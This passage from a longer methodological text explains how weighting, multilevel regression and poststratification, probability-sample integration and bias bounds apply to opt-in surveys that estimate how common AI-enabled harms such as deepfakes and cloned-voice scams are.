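The best adjustment removed about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method, since no complicated procedure beat simple raking by more than 0.3 points. Raking did no better with 8,000 interviews than with 2,000.

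Adding variables to the weighting helped when they were closely related to the survey question. The raw samples overstated political engagement, such as voting, by an average of 22.3 points, and a combination of matching, propensity weighting and raking that included political variables cut this to 10.6. The political variables did little to reduce bias on questions about family life. Surveys of AI harm usually weight on age, sex, ethnicity and region, which is discouraging because such variables removed less than a point of bias in this test.

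In 2021, Pew compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels, and Mercer and Lau published the full results. They weighted all six on 12 variables or combinations of variables, including religion, volunteering and how often people used the internet. Across 28 benchmarks, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the random panels by 2.6. The opt-in samples had an average error of 11.2 points for people under 30, but 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over, close to that of the random panels.

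The opt-in samples did worst on uncommon experiences. They overstated the share of adults who had received food stamps in the past year by 16 percentage points and the share who had received workers' compensation by 9. According to a government survey, 0.1% of adults had received at least three of four kinds of benefit in the past year. The opt-in samples' estimates were 6% to 9% after weighting, and even the random panels' estimate was 1%. Weighting could hardly have fixed this, because it relies on traits that respondents report, such as age, and many of the bogus respondents who probably caused much of the error also lied about their age or ethnicity.

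Enns and Marshall, who work for the survey firm Verasight, object that these three samples can't represent all opt-in surveys. Two of them drew on marketplaces that resell volunteers from many sources, and all three used simple quotas instead of the more sophisticated selection that some firms use. The objection is partly fair, but the sample drawn entirely from a single panel had an error of 6.1 points, compared with 6.4 and 5.0 for the other two. Matching also added very little in the 2016 tests. Vendors who want a quick figure on voice scams often buy the kind of sample that Mercer and Lau tested.

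The newest large comparison is more favorable to opt-in panels. In *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, Vehovar and Čehovin (2026) compared Slovenia's largest opt-in panel and its largest random panel with official and academic surveys on 1,034 items. They measured relative bias, the error divided by the benchmark. This is the better measure for a rare harm because an error of two percentage points is 40% of a 5% benchmark but only 4% of a 50% benchmark. The median relative bias was 14% for the random panel and 16% for the opt-in panel. They also applied the measure to Mercer and Lau's American data and found medians of 12% for random panels and 29% for opt-in panels.

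Slovenian volunteers may be more honest or less experienced at taking surveys for money, but the study doesn't test this. Its random panel also left out the 12% of people who don't use the internet, which may have narrowed the gap. The result does show that opt-in panels differ between countries, so it would be unreliable to apply Pew's average errors to a survey in Slovenia or the Slovenian result to Hiya's survey of Americans.

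In *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*, Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) used propensity weighting to adjust a sample of 822 Twitter users, who answered the same questions as a random sample of 1,972 adults. The Twitter users were younger and much more liberal. After weighting on demographics, political ideology and measures of personality and technology use, the differences between the two samples were not statistically significant for 25 of 27 political attitudes. This was a favourable case because ideology is an excellent predictor of political attitudes. With samples this small, a gap of about four percentage points on an evenly split question could also go undetected, and that is larger than the prevalence of most AI harms.

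### Why election polls do better

Opt-in surveys have their best record in elections. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2025) examined 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. On average, the polls missed the margin between the two parties by 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020. The error was not consistently related to how pollsters found their respondents, and opt-in polls sometimes did slightly better than polls that drew names from official lists of voters. Sides (2024) points out in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in 2020. Enns and Marshall add that all 81 random-sample polls in their 2020 data overestimated Joe Biden's support.

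Much of pollsters' success with weighting comes from one variable, how people voted last time. Suppose that 95% of the people who voted for party A four years ago will do so again, that 5% of party B's voters will switch to A, and that the two groups are equal in size. The true result is 50% for A. If people who now support A are twice as likely to join a panel as those who now support B, the raw poll puts A at 66.7%. Weighting by past vote makes the two groups equal in size again. A's share within each group is still overstated, but only slightly, at 97.4% instead of 95% and 9.5% instead of 5%, so the weighted estimate is 53.5%.

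The selection bias inside each group is as strong as before, with a participation ratio of 2, but it has little effect on the estimate because people who voted the same way last time nearly all vote the same way again. Pollsters also know the correct size of each group from the official count.

Weighting on past vote does not remove all the bias. People misremember or misreport how they voted, and some current voters did not vote in the previous election. AAPOR found that 2024 polls still overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points, the third presidential election in a row with an error in that direction. Polls with similar national results also differed widely on particular groups. Some showed Kamala Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points, and others showed her behind among them.

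Success in elections does not carry over to rare harms. Sides notes that YouGov ranked among the best American pollsters in ratings by the polling site FiveThirtyEight. YouGov also ran the misleading poll on Holocaust denial among young Americans and the withdrawn survey on churchgoing in England and Wales. Sides argues that one bad result shouldn't discredit every opt-in poll, and that trust should depend on the particular finding. That is right, so a good election forecast is weak evidence that a firm's figure on deepfakes is accurate.

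Defenders of random samples sometimes overstate their case too. In *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, Bilgen and Dutwin (2026) mention recent cases in which random-sample surveys gave an estimate of 5% and opt-in surveys gave 45% to 55%, but they don't name the surveys. Bilgen and Dutwin both work for NORC, which sells access to a random panel. Many of the highest fraud rates in their paper come from open links on social media, which are much easier to abuse than a managed panel.

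### What a survey of AI harm lacks

No known characteristic predicts who gets a cloned-voice call nearly as well as past vote predicts future vote. Time spent online might help, but Mercer and Lau weighted on frequency of internet use, and their opt-in samples still had large errors. The number of voice recordings and photographs a person has online might better predict whether they are targeted by voice cloning or sexual deepfakes. A survey could ask about this, but analysts would have no population figure to weight to, because nobody has a reliable count of how many people have such material online.

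An opt-in sample can be weighted on earlier experience of online scams, using Pew's figure of 73% of US adults, but the experience is too common for this to help much. Suppose 90% of the sample had experienced an online scam, including everyone who reported a deepfake call. Weighting that group down to 73% would lower the deepfake figure by about a fifth, so a reported 25% would become about 20%. Deepfake victims could still be several times as likely to join the sample as other people who had experienced online scams.

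Elections also let pollsters learn from their mistakes. Hundreds of pollsters forecast the same result, officials count the votes within weeks, and firms that were wrong can change their methods. AAPOR cautions that pollsters cannot tune surveys of other attitudes and behaviours as finely. Nobody counts all the deepfake calls, so a firm could overstate them threefold every year without finding out.

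A firm can at least add questions to a deepfake survey about things whose population rates are known, such as smoking or passport ownership. Large errors on those questions would be a good reason to distrust the survey's other estimates. Small errors would be a much weaker reason to trust them, because accuracy varies widely within one sample. All three of Mercer and Lau's opt-in samples came within two points, on average, of the candidates' true shares of the 2020 vote, but overstated the receipt of food stamps by an average of 16 points.

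## Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP)

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) adjusts a sample for many characteristics with less loss of precision than weighting. The analyst uses a model to estimate the answer for each type of person, then averages those estimates, weighting each by that type's share of the population. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed the method in 1997, and political scientists use it mostly to estimate opinion in places where a national survey has few respondents. Like weighting, it assumes that people who join the sample resemble people of the same type who don't.

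### From cells to a national figure

The analyst first divides the population into cells. Two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and four regions make 128 cells, one of which is women aged 18 to 29 who live in the South and have a degree.

The second step is to fit a multilevel logistic regression to the survey answers:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + \alpha^{\text{age}}_{a[i]} + \alpha^{\text{sex}}_{s[i]} + \alpha^{\text{edu}}_{e[i]} + \alpha^{\text{region}}_{r[i]}\right), \qquad \alpha^{\text{age}}_a \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{age}})$$

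Here $y_i$ is 1 if respondent $i$ reports the harm, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $\alpha$ raises or lowers it for the respondent's age group, sex and so on. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}(x) = e^x/(1+e^x)$ turns the sum into a probability. For example, a baseline of −3.9 gives a probability of 2.0%, and an age effect of +0.7 raises that to 3.9%.

The last part of the formula makes the model multilevel. It treats the effects of the age groups as draws from one bell curve centred on zero, whose width is estimated from the data. If the well-sampled age groups differ little, the curve is narrow, and a small group gets a very different estimate only if there is strong evidence for it. Education and region work the same way. Statisticians say that small groups "borrow strength" from larger ones.

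In the third step, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict a rate $\hat\theta_j$ for every cell, including cells with no respondents. The fourth step is to average the predictions, using the number of people $N_j$ in each cell, usually from a census:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j \hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Suppose 2,000 volunteers answer a question about a harm and 40 say yes. To keep the arithmetic short, take only four cells and a simple model that pulls every cell towards the overall rate of 2%. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives an approximate formula for this pull:

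$$\hat\theta_j \approx \frac{\bar y_j + \delta_j \bar y}{1 + \delta_j}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j \sigma_\theta^2}$$

Here $\bar y_j$ is the raw rate in the cell, $\bar y$ is the rate in the whole sample, and $n_j$ is the number of respondents in the cell. The variance of individual answers, $\sigma_j^2$, is about 0.0196 when 2% say yes. The standard deviation of the true rates across cells, $\sigma_\theta$, is assumed here to be one percentage point.

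| | Respondents | Said yes | Raw rate | Modelled rate | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Younger women | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 24% |
| Older men | 380 | 4 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 25% |
| Older women | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2.7% | 27% |
| National estimate | | | 3.9% | 2.1% | |

Averaging the raw rates gives a national figure of 3.9%, of which 2.7 points come from two older women. Their cell has only 20 respondents, so the model pulls its rate most of the way back to the overall rate. If one of the two women had misread the question, the raw estimate would drop to 2.6%, while the modelled estimate would drop less, to 1.9%.

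A fuller model would pull the estimate for older women towards the rate it predicts from their age and sex. Older men and younger women both reported the harm less often than average, so the predicted rate would be below 2%. But if scammers really were targeting older women, and 10% had suffered the harm, the model's estimate would be too low until many more of them had answered.

### Xbox users and the 2012 election

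*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) made MRP known as a method for convenience samples. Its data came from a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, which collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney.

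Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Combining these eight variables produced 176,256 cells, with an average of about two respondents each. One model estimated the chance that a person in each cell supported one of the two main candidates, and a second estimated the chance that a person who did so supported Barack Obama. The Census Bureau's surveys don't ask about party, so Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

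On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. The average error across the states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points, and the median error was 1.8. Even for women aged 65 and over, who were very rare on Xbox, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

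The result is impressive, but Wang and colleagues published it after the election, when they already knew who had won. They used only population data available before the vote, which limits how far they could have fitted the method to the known result. They also had exceptionally good predictors, since a person's party and previous vote largely indicate how they will vote.

In a further analysis of the Xbox panel, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that much of the apparent movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded. A yearly survey of AI harm could have the same problem. After a wave of news about voice cloning, people who believe they have received a cloned-voice call might be more likely to respond, and the survey would show a rise even if the number of calls had stayed the same.

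### Tests where MRP did less well

MRP may do no better than raking for a national figure. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* applied both methods to the 2016 opt-in samples that Mercer and colleagues used, on the four questions with the largest errors before weighting. With the same adjustment variables, the two methods removed equal amounts of bias from the national estimates, and both had a margin of error of about ±2 points for voter turnout.

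MRP did better than raking for some subgroups. It removed 12 points more bias from the estimate of how many Hispanic adults had voted in 2012, and its margin of error for that estimate was ±4 points instead of ±7. Much of the gain came from correcting for registered voters, who were overrepresented by 36 points among the Hispanic respondents. Pew's raking corrected registration only for the sample as a whole. Raking was more accurate for white adults and for people with a high-school education or less. Analysts must also build a separate MRP model for every question, whereas they can use one set of weights for a whole survey.

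Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, also tested how well MRP ranks places. They took 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans, and treated those respondents as the population. For each question they drew 200 random samples of 1,500 people, used MRP to estimate opinion in every state, and correlated the estimates with the true values. The average correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.50 for 33 of the 89.

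Because these samples were random, self-selection can't explain the poor results. MRP worked well when opinion differed a lot between states and when the model included state characteristics that predicted opinion, such as the presidential vote. On abortion, gay rights and stem-cell research the average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.51 on the other questions. Individual-level predictors, such as age and education, made little difference to the ranking. In a reply that Gelman (2013) published on a blog, Buttice and Highton added that a researcher with a single survey can hardly tell whether its MRP estimates are good or bad.

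The 2024 UK general election tested MRP on much larger samples. The British Polling Council's *The performance of the polls in the 2024 general election* lists seven final MRP projections, each based on 13,556 to 42,758 respondents. All seven overestimated Labour, projecting 420 to 470 seats when it won 412. Their projections for the Conservatives ranged from 68 to 126 seats, and the party won 121.

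The projection of 470 came from the polling firm Survation, whose 95% interval for Labour was 439 to 500 seats. Survation had estimated Labour's national vote share at 40.7%, but the actual share was 34.7%. *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) reweighted the respondents to match the true national shares and reran the model, which gave a median projection of 406 seats. The model had therefore translated votes into seats well, but the sample contained too many Labour voters even after the model adjusted for respondents' characteristics. Conventional polls also overstated Labour's share, by an average of 3.9 points.

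The pull towards the average also makes a party look weaker in its strong constituencies and stronger in its weak ones, so some firms stretch the estimates back out, a step called "unwinding". YouGov credits this step with helping it call several Conservative seats correctly. Hanretty argues that unwinding can conceal a bad sample, because the two errors partly offset each other. Pollsters know from past elections how much constituencies usually differ. Nobody knows this for AI harms, so an analyst would have no basis for deciding how far to stretch local estimates of deepfake victims.

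### Forty cases

If 2% of 2,000 respondents report a harm, there are only 40 cases across 128 cells, so at least 88 cells have none. The 50 US states would have fewer than one case each on average. The model's estimates for small groups therefore come almost entirely from its assumptions.

Suppose the model estimates a rate of 4% for adults under 30 and 1.5% for other adults. The estimate is then 2.0% for a state where 20% of adults are under 30 and 2.1% for a state where 24% are. Differences between states would mainly reflect their shares of young adults, and the estimates would hardly change if criminals had made many cloned-voice calls in one state and none in the other.

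The number of cases also limits how many predictors the model can use. An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have 10 to 20 cases per estimated parameter, so 40 cases would support two to four parameters. Comparing four age groups takes three. The rule is rough, and multilevel models relax it by pooling information across groups, but pooling can be unreliable when there are few cases.

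*When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure. In late 2020, researchers tested 4,799 blood donations in Melbourne for COVID-19 antibodies, and 77 (1.6%) were positive. As the team added adjustment variables, including postcode, sex and age group, to its MRP model one at a time, the estimated prevalence kept falling towards zero.

To check whether the estimate was falling because the adjustment was working or because the model was at fault, Kuh and colleagues used each model to predict the share of positives in the sample itself, which should stay close to 1.6% whichever variables the model includes. That prediction also fell, so the model was at fault. With vague starting assumptions about the coefficients, each new variable strengthened the pull towards the average. This changed the model's estimate of how often the test gave false positives, which lowered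 the prevalence estimate. An analyst who had fitted only the largest model would have published a figure that was too low without noticing the problem. The same check would be easy to run on any MRP estimate of AI harm.

### Predictors that the census does not record

The Xbox study depended on knowing how many voters of each party lived in each state. For AI harm, the best predictors are probably heavy chatbot use, earlier abuse and having many photographs or recordings online, and no census measures any of them. An analyst can include these characteristics in the regression but can't poststratify on them without population counts.

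In *Polarizing the Electoral Connection*, Kastellec, Lax and colleagues (2015) developed a way to poststratify by political party, which the census does not record. The analyst takes a second survey that measures the missing characteristic reliably, ideally a probability sample, and fits a model that predicts the characteristic from variables the census does record. The analyst then uses the model's predictions to divide each census cell by that characteristic.

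The tutorial *MRP with Noncensus Variables* works through an example with a census table of 12,000 rows. One row contains 23,948 young white women in Alabama who did not finish high school. A model estimates that about 7,139 of them are Democrats, 8,433 are Republicans and 8,376 are independents. Splitting every row this way gives 36,000 rows. The analyst makes 500 versions of the split table and combines each with a different draw of the predicted answers, so that the final margin of error includes the uncertainty in both the splits and the answers.

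The tutorial then tests the method on a sample of 5,000 in which Republicans were half as likely to appear as Democrats. The question was whether employers should be able to leave abortion out of their health insurance, and 43.4% of respondents in the full survey of 60,000 said they should.

| | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted sample | 38.9% | −4.5 points |
| MRP with census variables | 37.9% | −5.5 points |
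| MRP with party added | 41.7% | −1.7 points |
| Full survey | 43.4% | |

Adjusting for census variables alone made the estimate slightly worse, because the bias came from party. Adding party to the adjustment removed most of the bias. The conditions were ideal, though, because the survey that supplied the party shares was a random sample of the same 60,000 people who supplied the true answer.

For sexual deepfakes, the missing variable might be whether someone posts photographs publicly. Suppose a probability survey shows that 30% of the women in a cell do, compared with 60% of those in the opt-in sample. In the opt-in sample, 4% of the women who post photographs publicly report a deepfake, as do 1% of those who don't. Without splitting the cell by this variable, the estimated rate would be 2.8%. Splitting it and using the probability survey's 30% gives 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1%, or 1.9%. A probability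 survey of 1,000 people is too small to precisely measure a harm that affects one person in fifty, but it can measure a trait that 30% of people share to within about three percentage points.

The second survey has to come from outside the panel. In *Embedded multilevel regression and poststratification*, Li and Si (2022) studied food insecurity in New York City and estimated a missing table from the main sample itself. The missing variable was whether people had visited a food agency in the past year. Including it left the citywide estimate at around 9%, but among people with incomes under $35,000, the estimates were about 25% for visitors and 11% for non-visitors. Li and Si warn that the estimates remain biased if joining the sample depends on the missing variable. An online panel probably attracts people who spend a lot of time online, so researchers can't use its own members to estimate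 how common heavy chatbot use is.

The table also goes out of date. Wang and colleagues could use 2008 exit polls to study the 2012 election because party loyalties change slowly. Chatbot use is growing quickly, so a table even two years old could be badly wrong.

Sometimes the analyst knows what share of the population has each characteristic but not how the characteristics overlap. Suppose 20% of adults are under 30 and 30% of adults post photographs publicly. Suppose also that the harm affects 8% of adults under 30 who post and 1% of everyone else. If age and posting were unrelated, 6% of adults would be under 30 and post, and prevalence would be 1.4%. But the totals are also consistent with none or all of the adults under 30 posting, so prevalence could be anywhere from 1.0% to 2.4%.

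Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, proposes publishing this range instead of a single figure that rests on a guess about the overlap. In Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to tell regions with high support from those with low support. Marbach notes that political scientists usually ignore the uncertainty in tables they have pieced together, so their published margins of error are too narrow.

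### What MRP cannot repair

MRP leaves selection on the harm itself untouched. Si gives the bias that remains after poststratification as:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}(1-\psi_j)\left(\bar Y_{jR} - \bar Y_{jM}\right)$$

In each cell, $\psi_j$ is the share of people who take part, $\bar Y_{jR}$ is the true rate among them and $\bar Y_{jM}$ is the rate among those who don't. Only a tiny fraction of any cell joins an opt-in survey, so $1-\psi_j$ is almost 1 and nearly all of the difference between the two rates remains as bias. MRP adds further error by pulling estimates towards the average. If victims were three times as likely as non-victims to take part in every cell, the estimate for a rare harm would be roughly triple the true rate, as with weighting. Dividing the sample into thousands of cells would help only if the extra variables explained why victims join.

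Like the other corrections for opt-in samples, MRP assumes the answers are true, a weakness that *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out. Pooling reduces the damage from one or two false answers in a small cell. It helps much less when bogus respondents claim to be under 30, as they often do, because the model then estimates too high a rate for young people and applies it to every cell that contains them.

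An analyst can build the question's sensitivity and specificity into the model, as the Melbourne team did for its antibody test. The team had tested 800 blood samples from before the pandemic and got three positives, all of which must have been false. With so few errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%, so false positives could have made up between a twentieth and two-thirds of the study's positive results. No firm can check a survey question about deepfakes this way, so it would leave far more uncertainty.

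The surveys of sexual deepfakes described earlier used simpler methods than MRP, and it is unclear whether anyone has published an MRP estimate of an AI harm. MRP would work best for common experiences. In Common Sense Media's survey, 586 teenagers reported seeing AI-generated sexual content, which is enough to compare age groups or regions with some confidence. Only about 64 of them had seen such content depicting themselves, which is probably too few for the same comparisons.

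## Adding a probability sample and bounding the bias that remains

A probability survey of the harm itself avoids much of the trouble with opt-in panels because researchers decide whom to invite, but it has to be large to measure a rare harm precisely. If 1,000 randomly chosen adults answer and 2% report the harm, the estimate rests on 20 people, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. Estimates for subgroups are much less precise. If 200 of the respondents are under 30 and four of them report the harm, the interval for that age group runs from about 0.5% to 5%.

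Suppose an agency wants a margin of error no larger than a quarter of the prevalence, which means ±0.5 points when the prevalence is 2%. The number of random respondents it needs is:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{0.25^2\,p}$$

| True prevalence | Random respondents needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 180 |
| 10% | 550 |
| 2% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 61,000 |

Measuring change requires an even larger sample. An evaluator needs nearly 11,000 randomly sampled respondents before a new law and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in prevalence from 2% to 1.5%.

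Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, note that many organisations may lack the resources for a high-quality random survey. Researchers therefore often combine a small probability sample with a large opt-in one, a practice they call data integration. *On valid descriptive inference from non probability sample* (2019) concludes that random sampling may still be necessary in some situations, but needs far fewer resources when a large self-selected sample is also available.

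### Three ways to combine the samples

Usually, the volunteers answer background questions and the question about the harm. The probability sample only needs to include answers to the same background questions, so an existing government survey can often serve as that sample.

The first method estimates each volunteer's chance of joining. Elliott and Valliant break this chance into four parts: having internet access, volunteering for the panel, receiving an invitation to the survey and responding to it. The survey firm can work out the last two from its own records, but the chance of volunteering is hard to estimate. The analyst therefore estimates the overall chance by comparing the volunteers with the probability sample:

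$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{selected for probability sample} \mid x_i)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{from probability sample} \mid x_i)}{\Pr(\text{from opt-in sample} \mid x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the volunteer's background characteristics. The first factor adjusts for uneven selection in the probability sample, and the second is the ordinary propensity weight, which was 3 for the women over 65 in the earlier example. If the probability sample invited such women at twice the usual rate, their weight falls from 3 to 1.5.

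Ignoring a probability survey's own weights when combining it with a non-probability sample can cause large errors. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, simulated a population whose true average they knew. Pooling the two samples without those weights gave estimates 14% to 17% too high. Their method, which used the weights, came within 0.5%.

The second method fills in the answers missing from the probability sample. The analyst uses the volunteers to fit a model that predicts the harm from background characteristics, applies it to every member of the probability sample, and averages the predictions using that survey's weights. This resembles MRP, except that the probability sample replaces the census table. The model can therefore use characteristics that censuses don't record, such as whether someone posts photographs publicly.

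Each method fails if its model is wrong. The third, doubly robust estimation, uses both models:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} d_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i \in B} d_i} + \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i\,(y_i - m_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}$$

$A$ is the opt-in sample and $B$ is the probability sample. For each person, $y_i$ is the answer about the harm, $m_i$ is the predicted answer, $w_i$ is the weight from the joining model and $d_i$ is the probability survey's own weight. The first term is the estimate from filling in answers. The second is the average prediction error among the volunteers, weighted to represent the population.

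Take the earlier example of public photographs, in which too many volunteers post them and a true prevalence of 1.9% therefore appears as 2.8%.

| Joining model includes posting | Harm model includes posting | Filled-in estimate | Correction | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.9% | 0 | 1.9% |
| Yes | No | 2.8% | −0.9 | 1.9% |
| No | Yes | 1.9% | 0 | 1.9% |
| No | No | 2.8% | 0 | 2.8% |

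The doubly robust estimate is right if either of its two models is right. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, leaving an important variable out of one model produced an error of about 25% in the method that relied on that model alone, while the doubly robust error stayed below 0.2%.

They did not simulate the case in which both models are wrong, which is the more likely problem in surveys of AI harm. Both models use the same background questions, so if victims join for a reason that no question captures, both models miss it. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) gives the same guarantee, also on the condition that one of the two models is correct.

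Chen and colleagues also applied their method to real data, 9,301 responses that Pew gathered from nine opt-in samples in 2015. Of these respondents, 51% had done volunteer work, compared with 25% of adults in a large government survey. The raw share who had taken part in school groups was 21.0%, and adjusting for demographic variables such as age, race and education lowered it only to 20.7%. Adding more variables, including volunteer work, lowered it to 13.1%. There was no official figure to check this against, but a fall is what one would expect given the excess of volunteers. With the same variables, weighting alone and filling in answers alone gave between 13.3% and 13.7%, so the choice of background questions mattered much more than the choice of method.

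Combining 20,000 volunteers with a probability sample of 1,000 gives the 1.9% in the example a margin of error of about ±0.2 points. A random sample would need about 17,000 respondents to match that. But the estimate assumes that only posting affects who joins. If victims were 1.5 times as likely to join as other people with the same posting habits, the estimates would centre on 2.8%, and the margin of error would still be less than ±0.3 points.

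Elliott and Valliant advise against using opt-in samples for critical estimates unless researchers are reasonably certain that both the opt-in sample and the probability sample contain the variables that explain who opted in. They add that an agency with a large enough probability sample probably doesn't need the opt-in data.

Researchers can learn more by asking both samples about the harm. Suppose 6% of the volunteers report it, but only 2% of 1,000 random respondents do. If everyone answered truthfully, victims would be 3.1 times as likely as others to join the panel, though given sampling error in the random survey, the ratio could be as low as about 2.1 or as high as about 5.7. In practice, false answers account for some of the gap. An analyst could use the same ratio to correct next year's opt-in survey, but only if the bias is stable, and it was not in YouGov's churchgoing surveys.

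### Using the probability sample to find bogus respondents

None of these methods removes false answers, but a probability sample can help with that too, as SSRS explained in *How Machine Learning, and a Parallel Probability Sample, Can Help Detect Bad Data* (2025). SSRS, which conducted Pew's 2026 reference survey, sells access to a random panel and uses this method in one of its products.

SSRS gives the same questionnaire to both samples and trains an algorithm called an isolation forest on the random one. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and scores people by how quickly the splits separate them from everyone else. People with unusual combinations of answers separate quickly. SSRS then flags any volunteer whose score is more extreme than 99% of the scores in the random sample.

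In SSRS's test survey, about 7% of the volunteers said they received workers' compensation, Social Security and food stamps, a combination that almost nobody has. After SSRS removed the flagged volunteers, that share fell to about 3%. The share who gave implausibly many yes answers fell from about 6% to under 2%. Training the algorithm on the volunteers alone worked much worse, because odd answers don't stand out in a sample that contains many of them.

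The improvement is partly automatic, because the algorithm removes people for giving combinations of answers like these. If 3% of the remaining volunteers still claim something that is true of almost nobody, the sample is not clean enough to measure a harm that affects 2% of people. The method could also remove genuine victims, since someone who has received a cloned-voice call, lost money to a scam and found a fake nude of themselves online would give an unusual combination of answers. SSRS recognises the general risk, so it flags only extreme scores.

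### Trying several participation ratios

Most published figures on AI harm have no parallel probability sample, but an analyst can still calculate what the true prevalence would be under various participation ratios. The table gives these calculations for three survey results, assuming that all the answers are true.

| Participation ratio | Ten-country deepfake survey: 2.2% | Thorn, deepfake nudes: 6% | Hiya, deepfake calls: 25% |
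|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 11.3% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 6% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The true rate behind Thorn's "1 in 17" could therefore be anywhere from about one in nine to one in 79. These bounds depend on the range of ratios assumed in the table, and *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* points out that such values come from guesses or from other studies that may not carry over. Two known ratios are about 1.6 for vaccination in the Facebook survey, after weighting, and 1.74 for Landon's supporters in the *Literary Digest* poll. Neither case involved a harm, and scam victims may be more willing to respond than vaccinated people or Landon's supporters were, while victims of sexual deepfakes may be less willing.

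Ratios below 1 deserve as much attention as ratios above 1. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* covers surveys in seven African countries in which some people did not take the HIV test. Standard adjustments assume that these people resemble participants with the same characteristics, and they changed most countries' estimates only slightly. Models that allowed participation to depend on HIV status itself gave higher estimates in several cases, though results varied across countries.

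An analyst who also has an estimate of false answers should correct for those first and then for participation. In the earlier example with a specificity of 97%, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowered a reported 6% to 3.4%. Participation ratios from 0.5 to 2 then give estimates from 6.7% down to 1.8%.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to find out what data show without any assumption about the people who are missing. Suppose a share $f$ of the population is in the sample and a share $s$ of the sample reports the harm. At one extreme, nobody outside the sample is affected. At the other, everybody is:

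$$f s \;\le\; p \;\le\; f s + (1-f)$$

If 10,000 of 260 million adults take a survey and 6% report a harm, the number who have experienced it could be anywhere from 600 to everyone except the 9,400 who said no. Prevalence could therefore be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The width of this range is $1-f$, where $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, so it is still 50 percentage points when half the population has answered.

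That range is too wide to set policy with, but it is a useful starting point because it shows how much of a published figure comes from assumptions and what each assumption contributes. Assuming that victims are at least as likely to join as non-victims lowers the top of the range from nearly 100% to 6%. Assuming that they are at most five times as likely raises the bottom to 1.3%. A reader who rejects either assumption knows which end of the range to distrust.

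### An index of selection bias

*Indices of non-ignorable selection bias for proportions estimated from non-probability samples* (Andridge, West, Little and colleagues, 2019) develops a method between these two that uses the background data to limit the range. Its index depends on a number, $\phi$, that no data can determine and that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, joining the sample depends only on background characteristics, as weighting assumes, and at 1 it depends only on the answer.

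The analyst first uses the volunteers to predict the harm from characteristics such as age and education, which gives each person a score. The volunteers' average score is then compared with the population's, which the analyst can calculate from census data. If the volunteers have the characteristics of likely victims more often than the population does, they probably include too many victims as well. The method shifts the estimate by:

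$$\text{shift} = \frac{\phi + (1-\phi)\,r}{\phi\,r + (1-\phi)} \times d$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two average scores, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the score and the underlying tendency to say yes. The model multiplies $d$ by $r$ when $\phi$ is 0, by 1 when it is 0.5, and by $1/r$ when it is 1. It then shifts a bell curve by the result and converts the curve into a percentage.

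Suppose 6% of volunteers report a harm and their average score is 0.2 standard deviations above the population's. If the scores vary equally in both groups, the estimates are:

| | $\phi = 0$ | $\phi = 0.5$ | $\phi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate predictors ($r = 0.4$) | 5.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Weak predictors ($r = 0.15$) | 5.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |

With weak predictors, the range is too wide to be of much use.

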